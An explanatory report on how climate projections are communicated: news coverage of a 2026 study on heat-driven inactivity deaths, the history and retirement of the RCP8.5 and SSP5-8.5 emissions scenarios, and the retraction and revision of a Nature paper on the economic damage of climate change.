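None of these five reports uses the scenarios' official names, but little is lost because most readers understand "low emissions" better than "SSP1-2.6". In *Physical activity drops as temperatures rise. That's deadly*, Harvey (2026) explained without jargon that how fast the toll grows depends on how fast the planet warms. Her opening sentence is less careful. She wrote that rising temperatures are already "contributing to the deaths of hundreds of thousands", but the paper estimates deaths from heat-related inactivity only for mid-century.

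News outlets also chose different numbers for the headline. Farrant (2026), in *Global warming could make exercise harder and kill 500,000 more people*, rounded to half a million a year. Science Media Centre Spain chose "more than half a million", which is true only of the intermediate and high scenarios. The summary of The Washington Post's *Inactivity in a warming world could spur hundreds of thousands of deaths* (2026) gives the SSP2-4.5 results, "up to 520,000" deaths and $2.59 billion in lost productivity. A Russian report on the Post's story, Подмосковье сегодня's *Жара убивает незаметно*, likewise gives 470,000 to 520,000 deaths a year. The Post seems to have left out the high-emissions scenario, which would be defensible given the dispute over SSP5-8.5. But a reader who saw "up to 520,000" in one place and "up to 700,000" in another could easily conclude that scientists had published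 two conflicting estimates.

### "If nothing is done"

The British news site JOE (2026) made the largest error. It reported that between 470,000 and 700,000 people "could die within the next 24 years", which turns an annual number into a total and makes the projected harm look much smaller. If annual deaths rose evenly from zero in 2026 to the projected level in 2050, the total would be roughly 5.6 to 8.4 million, about twelve times as many.

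The story had other errors, one making the harm seem smaller and one making it seem larger. JOE wrote that inactivity would "decrease" with heat, when the paper projects an increase. It also told readers, citing Jim Dale, the founder of British Weather Services, that the research's figures "are an understatement". Dale had told the newspaper Metro, which JOE quoted, only that the toll might turn out much higher, and that this would depend partly on how fast the climate changes.

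The web address and search title of JOE's story add that the deaths will happen "if nothing is done". This is wrong for the figure of 470,000, which estimates the deaths that would still occur under SSP1-2.6, a scenario in which the world cuts emissions substantially. In the paper's results, moving from the highest scenario to the lowest prevents about a third of the deaths, but a reader who attributes the whole range to inaction would expect strong climate policy to prevent all of them.

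The phrase doesn't fit the 700,000 well either. JOE itself reports that without greater action the world is on track for 2.7 to 3.1°C of warming by 2100, which is much closer to SSP2-4.5 (521,000 deaths a year) than to SSP5-8.5. Calling high-emissions scenarios "business as usual" causes similar confusion.

The phrase "nothing is done" is partly right if it refers to adapting to heat. The researchers assume that people will respond to heat as they did from 2000 to 2022, so none of the three results accounts for new shaded streets or cooled gyms. "If nothing is done to help people stay active in the heat" would have been a fair condition for all three numbers. But in a story about climate change, most readers would probably take "nothing is done" to refer to emissions.

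The Indian site Asianet Newsable used the same framing as JOE, warning of deaths "if immediate action is not taken", though it correctly described them as annual. AJMC's *Health Equity & Access Weekly Roundup* (2026) did better by attaching "without stronger mitigation" only to the figure of 700,000.

A headline has no room for three scenarios, but one sentence in the story can state the conditions: "By around 2050, heat could cause about 470,000 additional deaths a year by making people less active if the world cuts emissions quickly, and about 700,000 if emissions are very high."

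### Errors that began in the paper

Some of the confusion comes from how the researchers wrote up their results. In the abstract, they put the word "annual" before the productivity losses but not before the deaths, although the results section makes clear that both are annual. Anyone who read only the abstract could have made JOE's mistake.

Samantaroy reported that activity in the hottest regions would decline by 4% "for each month" above 27.8°C. In the paper's results, inactivity rises by a total of 4 percentage points by 2050 in the worst-affected places. But in a summary panel near the start of the paper, the researchers include this figure in a sentence about the effect of each extra hot month, so Samantaroy's reading was natural.

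García-Witulski and colleagues also call their results "forecasts" and write that rising temperatures "will lead to" substantial increases. They describe the whole range from SSP1-2.6 to SSP5-8.5 as "plausible". A journalist who left out the scenarios after reading this was following the researchers' language. Mathur's story, *Climate change may make millions too inactive to exercise by 2050*, was more careful than the abstract because it ties the rise in inactivity to "future emission scenarios" and describes the deaths as occurring every year.

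### Press releases as a source of exaggeration

The coverage of one paper can't show how often conditions disappear from the news, or whether this paper was covered more or less accurately than most. It also can't show who introduced a phrase such as "if nothing is done", since a reporter, an editor or a press officer could have written it. The Week's *Climate change is fueling a physical inactivity crisis* quotes a press release for the number of deaths, so at least one newsroom used a source other than the paper. Researchers have to compare many papers with their press releases and news stories to find out where exaggeration usually begins.

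*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared three kinds of claim across 462 press releases on health research, the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Twenty leading British universities issued the press releases in 2011. A claim counted as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

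| Kind of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers to change their behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already present in the universities' press releases. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage. Their comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. Since they compared the releases and news stories with the original papers, they could not detect exaggeration in the papers themselves.

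Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested cause and effect more directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. For a random subset of releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases, compared with 52% for the other releases. The difference is small partly because press offices did not always accept the changes. Among releases that carried matching wording, the share was 60%, compared with 32% among the rest, though this comparison was not randomised. The more accurate releases received about as much coverage as the others.

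Neither team studied scenarios. Leaving out "under high emissions" is a different fault from inflating a causal claim, and news stories may keep or drop the scenario for different reasons. Still, the trial gives press officers some reason to think they could put the scenario next to the number without losing coverage.

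## Did climate research rely on an emissions scenario that was too high?

The figure of 700,000 additional deaths a year from inactivity depends on SSP5-8.5. For about fifteen years, researchers used that scenario or its predecessor, RCP8.5, as the standard picture of a world without climate policy. In April 2026, the designers of the next set of scenarios judged emissions that high to be implausible. Researchers relied too much on the two scenarios as a guide to where the world was heading. But running them was not a mistake in itself, and the world could still reach the temperatures projected under them, though probably later.

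### The choice of RCP8.5 in 2011

Climate models take so much computing time that modelling groups agree to use the same few emissions pathways. In 2011, researchers chose four from many thousands of published scenarios. One of them, RCP8.5, represented the high end of the baselines, which were the scenarios without climate policy. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, puts it near the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten of the published baselines were lower. That doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening, because the baselines weren't a random sample of possible futures. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that its creators described it as a "very high baseline emission scenario".

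In RCP8.5, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. When oil reserves run out later in the century, people turn coal into fuel for their vehicles. These assumptions seemed less strange in 2011 than they do now. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% in the previous decade, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Many researchers at the time expected about 4°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, according to Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*.

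Some researchers even thought the baselines were too low. In a 2008 article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and his co-authors criticized the assumption that economies would move away from carbon without any policy to make them, calling it "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". Pielke later became one of the most persistent critics of RCP8.5.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

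Pielke's *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios* traces the confusion to the other pathways of 2011. In the original plan, RCP4.5 was a "very low" baseline, RCP6.0 a "medium" one and RCP8.5 a "very high" one, and only RCP2.6 was purely a climate policy scenario. But the researchers also wanted RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 to represent worlds with climate policy. They ended up choosing model runs with climate policy for both, which left RCP8.5 as the only pathway from a run without it. Pielke and Justin Ritchie showed in a 2021 paper that the runs chosen for RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 each had their own no-policy baseline, well above 4.5 or 6.0 watts per square metre.

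The finished set therefore looked like one baseline and three policy scenarios. Richard Moss, another leader of the work, warned in a presentation that RCP8.5 was not the reference scenario for the other three. Few researchers seem to have taken notice. Pielke says that tens of thousands of papers later treated RCP8.5 as the reference and the lower pathways as the result of climate policy. (He also writes that "no one spoke up", which seems to contradict his own account of Moss's warning.) For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, describes RCP8.5 as "business-as-usual" and the other three pathways as reductions in emissions.

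Such comparisons can exaggerate what climate policy achieves. Suppose researchers find 100,000 heat deaths under RCP8.5 and 40,000 under RCP4.5 (both numbers are invented), and credit climate policy with saving 60,000 lives. If a world without climate policy could have ended up near RCP4.5 anyway, policy might deserve little of the credit. Hausfather and colleagues, who disagree with Pielke about much else, accept this possibility because some of the original baselines had carbon dioxide emissions as low as RCP4.5, depending on the model and the assumptions about society.

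Experts on scenarios describe RCP8.5 in ways that seem to conflict. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the 2026 scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that researchers had developed it "as a no-climate-policy scenario". An interviewer asked Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to lead the work on both the 2011 and the 2026 scenarios, whether "business as usual" or "no mitigation" had ever been a fair description. Pielke quotes his answer: "No, that was always a wrong way to describe it." Both men have a point, because RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy but was only one of many possible scenarios without it, and its emissions were high even among those.

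"Business as usual" can mean a future with no climate policies or the future we are heading towards. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who in 2021 defended the label as "100% accurate" for a fossil-fuelled path with no climate policies. Their defence is reasonable in the first sense, but a reader who assumes the second would come away with a forecast that the scenario's creators never made.

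### The case against RCP8.5

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made the best-known early criticism of RCP8.5 in 2017. They argued that its "return to coal" was "exceptionally unlikely" because it required an unprecedented fivefold increase in coal use, and they questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal.

Their point about the amount of coal is weaker than it looks. *Reserves* are known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. *Resources* also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that even in their new High scenario, people burn considerably more fossil fuel than today's total reserves, though considerably less than the estimated resources. Exceeding reserves can't be enough to make a scenario implausible, or High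 would be implausible too. The better objection to RCP8.5 is that people would have to choose coal on an enormous scale, even for driving, while the alternatives were getting cheaper.

In 2019, Hausfather and Ritchie wrote that about 3°C of warming, rather than 4 or 5°C, had become the new "business as usual". A year later, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, because falling clean-energy costs and the plateau in coal use were making it less plausible every year. Gavin Schmidt replied in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that he would be happy to drop the term "business as usual", but that this was "just not very substantive".

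That is probably right for a climate modeller, because the physics in a model doesn't change with the name of the scenario. The name matters much more in research on harm, where readers use it to judge how seriously to take the number. According to a report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline has created "a bias towards alarm" in that research. The newspaper also notes that scientists regularly paired RCP8.5 with milder scenarios in US federal and IPCC assessments. Readers of those assessments could see the alternatives, but many would still have taken RCP8.5 for the world without climate policy.

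### The defence from past emissions

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They compared total emissions rather than emissions in single years, because warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The total in RCP8.5 was within 1% of the historical total. They also found that RCP8.5 was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and they considered its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible".

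Critics answered that two errors had cancelled out in RCP8.5's total emissions. The scenario had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use, such as clearing forests. But the growth of emissions in RCP8.5 comes from fossil fuels, so that error would become more important over the century. The critics also objected that Schwalm and colleagues' assumptions about future land use didn't fit either generation of scenarios. When the critics applied the same method to the newer scenarios, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 matched near-term totals much better than SSP5-8.5.

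The critics' argument is convincing, and later emissions have strengthened it. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then grew more slowly. Over the past decade, they have been closer to RCP4.5.

Schwalm and colleagues made a better argument when they recommended RCP8.5 mainly for risks up to the middle of the century, because the choice of scenario makes less difference to the temperature over that period. In Hausfather's analysis of the 2026 scenarios, the world passes 2°C in the 2040s under High and around 2050 under Medium. A high scenario therefore exaggerates harm in 2050 less than harm in 2100, but the estimate for 2050 can still be too high. In the research on inactivity, projected deaths around 2050 were about a third higher under SSP5-8.5 than under SSP2-4.5.

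### Which scenarios did the designers call implausible?

Van Vuuren and colleagues write in an April 2026 paper that the high emission levels of the previous round, "quantified by SSP5-8.5", have become implausible. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, says they reached the same conclusion about SSP3-7.0. They don't write this in the body of their paper, which never names SSP3-7.0.

Pielke's claim is still a reasonable inference from their choices. They asked for a High scenario with emissions "as high as plausible". According to Hausfather, emissions in the final version total about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. In SSP3-7.0 they total 5,140 billion tonnes, about a third more. If High is at the upper limit of what is plausible, then emissions in SSP3-7.0 are implausibly high.

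*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) also compared the standard scenarios with a large set of probabilistic emissions projections. It found that the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5 was well below 1%. The 95th percentile of the projections was 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year below SSP3-7.0, so the chance of annual emissions exceeding those of SSP3-7.0 was under 5%. These probabilities rest on judgments that Van Vuuren and colleagues consider too contested to adopt for their own scenarios.

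The designers called SSP5-8.5 implausible and set their highest scenario well below SSP3-7.0, but they did not call SSP3-7.0 implausible.

The difference matters for the projection of 80,010 additional deaths a year in 854 European cities at the end of the century, which assumes SSP3-7.0. That scenario's warming is less extreme than its emissions, because 3.7°C is within the range for the High scenario. The projection reflects a very pessimistic scenario, but readers can't dismiss it as physically impossible.

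### The final scenarios of 2026

The April 2026 paper contained only illustrative versions of the new scenarios. The final emissions data became public on 1 September. The table gives Hausfather's estimates for all seven scenarios, with two older ones for comparison. Brackets show the 5th to 95th percentiles.

| Scenario | Emissions path | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
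|---|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a decline to net zero | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
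| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As little time above 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| *SSP3-7.0 (older)* | No climate policy | 5,140 | 3.7 |
| *SSP5-8.5 (older)* | No climate policy, very high fossil fuel use | about 7,600 | 4.7 |

The highest scenario in the newest generation has roughly half the emissions of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather ran the top scenarios from the three previous generations, going back to 2000, through the same simple model, and all reached 4.6 to 4.9°C in 2100. This is the first time in four generations that the top of the range has come down.

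Emissions fell again between the illustrative and the final versions. Pielke calculates that fossil carbon dioxide up to 2100 dropped from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in High and from 3,098 to 2,528 in Medium, about a fifth in each. (His totals are lower than those in the table partly because he leaves out land use.) Yet the estimated temperatures hardly changed. Hausfather and colleagues had put the illustrative Medium scenario at 2.8°C and High at 3.3°C, and Hausfather's September estimates for the final versions are 2.9°C and 3.3°C. The scenarios include other causes of warming, so a large cut in fossil carbon dioxide need not produce an equally large cut in warming. All of these temperatures are provisional until the full climate models have finished running the scenarios.

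None of the seven scenarios is a replacement for "business as usual". High describes a world that turns away from current trends, with collapsing climate policy, resurgent nationalism and slower progress in clean energy. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. Pielke expects some researchers to use High as a baseline anyway. He suggests using the range between Medium-to-Low and Medium instead, because it spans most estimates of where current policies and national pledges would lead.

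The low end of the range has also moved. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C before falling. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reported that scientists had retired both the best-case and worst-case scenarios.

### An error from the start, or real progress?

Some commentators treat the retirement of RCP8.5 as a success for climate policy. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) states that the retirement is "not a sign of mistakes in the science" and that the Paris Agreement seems to be yielding results. Andrew King, who helped design the new set of scenarios, calls it "a sign of progress" in the University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*. Smith told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

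Pielke sees the same event as the overdue correction of an error. He argues that the scenario was flawed from the start and that choosing a single baseline made the flaw much more damaging. The three baselines planned in 2011 would have covered most of the range of the 2026 scenarios. Over the following decade, the range of official baselines became narrower and more extreme. He writes that if researchers had kept the wide range, the 2026 revision would have looked like a slight readjustment.

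Hausfather and colleagues think both readings are partly right, and they try to quantify them. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the illustrative Medium scenario, which reaches 2.8°C. Crediting the whole difference to climate policy and clean energy would be fair only if the world had been on course for RCP8.5, and nobody knows what course it was on.

As a better starting point, they use the average of the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's scenario database, about 3.5°C. They estimate real progress as the drop from 3.5 to 2.8°C, or 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C is the difference between RCP8.5 and the average baseline. It doesn't count as warming avoided through action, because RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome.

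They compare this with two other estimates. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national policies, lowered its estimate from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

The 0.7°C could be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues note that their database dates from 2022, so some of its baselines already include cheaper clean energy, and the real progress since 2011 may be slightly larger. But the baselines as a group may have assumed too much coal. Hausfather and Ritchie wrote in 2019 that the coal boom of the 2000s was not necessarily typical of the longer term. If the baselines did assume too much, part of the 0.7°C would also correct an overestimate rather than measure progress. Averaging a database is also a judgment, since ten similar scenarios from one team would count ten times.

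It's harder still to say how much of the progress came from the Paris Agreement. Hausfather and colleagues think clean energy would have become cheaper even without it. But they think policy contributed to the falling costs, because German and Japanese subsidies and later Chinese investment helped make solar power cheap. The European Commission is therefore more confident in its statement about Paris than the evidence allows.

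On any reading, the 1.0°C matters most for published estimates of harm. Researchers who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" overstated the warming to expect without climate policy by about that much, even by the standards of the time.

### Why 4°C is still possible

Lower emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming but don't rule it out. RealClimate (2026) describes the link between emissions and impacts as a chain of uncertain steps. If the land and oceans absorb less carbon than expected and the climate is also more sensitive than expected, a moderate emissions scenario can lead to impacts researchers had associated with a high one.

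Hausfather and colleagues estimate 2.1 to 3.7°C of warming by 2100 (5th to 95th percentile) under the illustrative version of the Medium scenario, with about a 2% chance of reaching 4°C. The range for the High scenario is 2.5 to 4.4°C, which includes 4°C. For the final version of Medium, Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 at about 3%.

The odds rise after 2100, because the planet keeps warming as long as carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. By 2150, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 25% under Medium and 60% under High, and High has a roughly 20% chance of reaching 5°C. In the illustrative versions, warming under High eventually comes close to that of the old RCP8.5. Hausfather had reached a similar conclusion in a review of research on current policies. The central estimate was below 3°C, but he found it difficult to exclude 4°C or more if emissions continue after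 2100 or the climate responds strongly.

Older studies of harm under RCP8.5 therefore still have value. A study of crops or heat deaths at 4°C can show the effects of that much warming, if readers treat it as a result for 4°C and not for the year 2090. Hausfather and colleagues go further and write that the damages in the older simulations "remain very much in play", partly because the IPCC now finds higher risks at a given temperature. That is a fair warning about a small risk, but a 2 or 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 under current policies is very different from what readers would have understood by "business as usual".

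High scenarios also help researchers study processes that a mild scenario might never trigger. RealClimate gives the melting of ice sheets as an example. Van Vuuren and colleagues want to use the High scenario to show where the climate might pass tipping points and where known ways of adapting would stop working.

### From a research label to US politics

The dispute reached US politics well before the scenario was retired. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, a list of policies for a second Trump administration. It proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

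President Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", cited RCP8.5 as an example of federal agencies using science in a "highly misleading manner". The order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case that assumes more coal use than estimated recoverable reserves would allow, and notes that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Both statements reflect the published criticism. But the order also says that agencies had used RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which was legitimate as long as they didn't call it the expected future.

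Trump's Truth Social post of 16 May 2026 was much less accurate. He wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its own projections, RCP8.5, "were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC, which he presumably meant, doesn't create scenarios and had admitted nothing. The new set of scenarios came from a separate group of modellers, who had asked the IPCC only for comments. Several news outlets repeated the mistake of calling RCP8.5 the IPCC's scenario.

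Trump also confused a scenario with a projection. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that the world's emissions would not follow SSP5-8.5, but they did not say that models had miscalculated how much warming those emissions would cause. Still, scientists who had called RCP8.5 "business as usual" made this confusion more likely, because people reasonably expect business as usual to happen.

### The letter to New Zealand's councils

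Climate scenarios can affect people who have never heard of them. In New Zealand, councils use them to map areas at risk of flooding and erosion. The environment ministry briefing *The use of climate scenarios in New Zealand's regulatory framework* explains how the scenarios then influence regional plans, design standards and decisions on what people may build. On the Kapiti Coast, near Wellington, residents complained in a documentary that their council had added hazard warnings based on RCP8.5 to their property records. Pielke quotes one of them, who blamed the warnings for falling house prices and soaring insurance costs. This is one resident's impression, not a measurement of the scenario's effect on prices.

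In July 2026, Watts, the minister responsible for both climate change and local government, wrote to every council. His *Letter from Minister Watts regarding climate change assumptions in council planning* (Watts, 2026) describes RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as "less likely, high-impact emissions scenarios" that are useful for stress tests. He writes that councils should not automatically treat them as the most likely future when deciding on infrastructure, land use or local taxes. He asks councils to name their main planning scenario and explain the choice, show the cost of planning for a higher one, and build in stages where they can.

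Watts asks councils to use a range of scenarios "including medium and high-end scenarios", and he doesn't call RCP8.5 implausible. This is more moderate than Pielke's introduction to the letter, which claimed that Watts had told every council "to stop planning around RCP8.5". Watts's request that councils name their main scenario and give reasons is good practice. According to interest.co.nz's *Officials to do stocktake of council practices as government raises concerns*, he also ordered a review of what councils were doing and asked for independent scrutiny of large climate projects. Opposition politicians accused him of short-term thinking and argued that money saved on preparation would be spent on repairs after the next storm.

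The councils' association, LGNZ (2026), replied on 16 July that it knew of no evidence that councils commonly relied on high-end scenarios inappropriately. It also pointed out, correctly, that central government's own guidance encouraged councils to consider SSP5-8.5 in some circumstances. The Ministry for the Environment had told a member of the public that the national adaptation plan recommends both SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5, alongside other scenarios, for detailed assessments of hazards up to 2130. A council that ignored this advice could have faced legal challenges. LGNZ asked for a single national standard instead of a separate review by each council.

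Neither letter shows whether councils spent too much. Watts gives no example of an unnecessary project, and LGNZ says it knows of no widespread problem but does not base this on a survey. Whether a council spent too much would also depend on what it was building. A sea wall or a hospital may have to last into the next century, when the planet would still be warming under High, and allowing for that now may be cheaper than rebuilding later.

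Van Vuuren made a similar distinction when an interviewer told him about the property records. He said he would find RCP8.5 useful information if he owned a house with a risk in 2150. But he thought it would be "completely unfair" if something so uncertain and distant largely determined the value of a home with a thirty-year mortgage. A buyer can make that distinction only if the hazard warning gives both the scenario and the date.

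## Do the steps from warming to damage overstate the harm?

A projection can overstate harm even if its scenario is sound, because researchers can make mistakes when they convert warming into deaths or lost income. The best-known recent example is "The economic commitment of climate change", a 2024 paper in *Nature* that was retracted in December 2025. It projected the same loss by mid-century whatever the world did about emissions, so a milder scenario than RCP8.5 would not have corrected its mistakes.

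### How a hot year becomes lost income

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, projected that climate change would reduce the world's income by 19% within 26 years, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, gives the cost as $38 trillion a year by 2049. The loss is measured against income in a world without the effects of climate change, not today's income. If average incomes would otherwise grow by 50%, a 19% loss would still leave people about 22% richer than today.

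The researchers compared weather with economic growth in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. All three work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), whose *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains what was new in their method. They used regional instead of national data, included weather extremes and day-to-day swings as well as averages, and estimated how long the damage lasts. Earlier researchers had assumed that it either disappears at once or continues indefinitely.

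The harm depends heavily on how long a hot year's effect on growth lasts. Suppose a hot year slows a region's growth by 0.2 percentage points. If the effect lasts only that year, the region ends up 0.2% poorer. If growth is also 0.2 points lower in each of the next nine years, the region ends up about 2% poorer. The largest version of the model allowed for effects up to ten years later.

According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a critic named Hopper objected that adding up these delayed effects without letting them fade probably exaggerated the damage. He published his critique through the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks. Banks have a stake in the dispute because the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had just used the paper to update its scenarios. His objection is still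 reasonable, since many small and uncertain effects can add up to a large number.

### The faulty data from Uzbekistan

The paper projected a loss of 62% of output in 2100 under high emissions. In August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had found errors in the data for Uzbekistan. Woodward and Ballard (2025) reported in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that the projected loss in 2100 fell to 23% when Uzbekistan was excluded.

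The error affected the figures for 1995 to 1999. According to PIK, these came from United Nations reports and were converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. The two series didn't match, so the country's output seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000. Such a jump can wrongly appear as an effect of the weather in a model that estimates links between weather and growth.

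The size of the result was itself a reason to check it. Retraction Watch reports that Bearpark and his co-authors pointed out that 62% was about three times as high as similar earlier estimates, and that leaving out Uzbekistan brought the estimate close to those earlier ones. Hsiang told the Daily Herald that everyone who works with data has some responsibility to check that it is fit for purpose.

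Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, adds that the corrected loss was not statistically different from zero at any point in the century, and that the projection used RCP8.5. The 62% estimate therefore assumed emissions that were too high, and then overstated the damage from them because of bad data from one country.

### Why 20 regions are not 20 observations

Dividing each country into about 20 regions gave Kotz and colleagues many more data points, but much less additional information than they assumed. They treated different regions as uncorrelated, but when a national economy booms, most of its regions grow faster. *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (Schötz, 2025) examined the part of growth that Kotz and colleagues' model could not explain, and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 0 means no linear relationship and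 1 a perfect one.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* observations all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they reveal as much about their average as this number of independent observations:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65, the formula gives 20 / 13.35, or about 1.5 independent observations. This exaggerates the problem for the 2024 paper, because weather differs between regions and researchers can learn from those differences. But counting the regions as 20 independent observations still produces too narrow a range.

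When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the uncertainty grew so much that the losses under high and low emissions were not distinguishable before 2100. In the original analysis, they became distinguishable in 2049. Annual average temperature, the most important variable in the paper, no longer had a statistically significant effect. Adding all the climate variables to the model had raised the share of variation in growth it explained only from 25.5% to 29.1%.

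Schötz, who also works at PIK, writes that climate change poses substantial risks to the economy, but that the paper is not the robust evidence that policymakers need.

### The authors' revision

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth rates calculated across two data sources. They also added a control for trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The table combines the old and new results from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) with the ranges from PIK's answers to questions.

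| Mid-century result | Original (2024) | Revised (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss, central estimate | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Loss a year, in 2005 international dollars | 38 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Damage relative to the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | About 6 times | About 5 times |

The critics cut the loss in 2100 by nearly two-thirds when they left Uzbekistan out of the original model. The authors' revision hardly moved the central estimate, but it was a different test. It corrected the country's data instead of removing the country, changed the model as well, and looked at mid-century. PIK reports that when the authors also tried removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis, the estimate stayed within the main uncertainty range. That is only weak reassurance, because the range is now so wide.

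The range is also less certain than many readers would assume, because "likely" in climate research usually means a chance of about two in three. If the results followed a bell curve, a 95% range would run from roughly −8% to 43%, which includes a small gain.

The central estimate is also easy to misread. PIK states that global output could be 17% lower, but explains in brackets that this is an average of each region's percentage loss, weighted by population. It therefore describes the loss in a typical person's region, not the share of world output lost. In an invented example, two regions have equal populations. The rich one produces 100 and loses 10%, while the poor one produces 10 and loses 30%. The average loss is 20%, but total output falls by 13 out of 110, or about 12%.

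Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still leaves out many strong correlations, because distant regions can belong to the same economy. PIK (2025) replied in an email to the site that the correlations weaken with distance, which is why the authors chose a limit of 500 kilometres. They also showed how the ranges change if the limit is 1,000 kilometres, or if regions are grouped by country, as Schötz prefers.

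Schötz's measurements support his side of this argument. Within a country, the average correlation is 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 for those further apart, so distance makes no difference. The correlation falls with distance only between regions of different countries, from 0.17 to about zero. An average over all pairs of regions would fall with distance simply because distant regions are usually in different countries.

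*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that they would submit a new version for peer review, but gave no date. The online record of the revised manuscript, *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), now points to a newer version. No peer-reviewed replacement seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the 17% figure is still provisional.

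### Do other estimates agree?

EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, defends the field by pointing to its own projections, which use different data and agree with those of Kotz and colleagues "in sign and order of magnitude". This agreement is useful evidence that the projected damage isn't an artefact of the Uzbek data, but it is a loose test, since losses of 6% and 31% would probably both pass.

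*Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* estimates a loss of 10% of output at 3°C of warming, and up to 17% in poorer countries at low latitudes. The 10% figure is lower than the 17% average loss that Kotz and colleagues still project for mid-century, when warming would probably be well below 3°C. Hopper doubts that economists can agree on any number. In a passage quoted by AEI, a conservative American think tank, he cites a paper that tested 800 plausible versions of the damage calculation and found results ranging from large gains to large losses.

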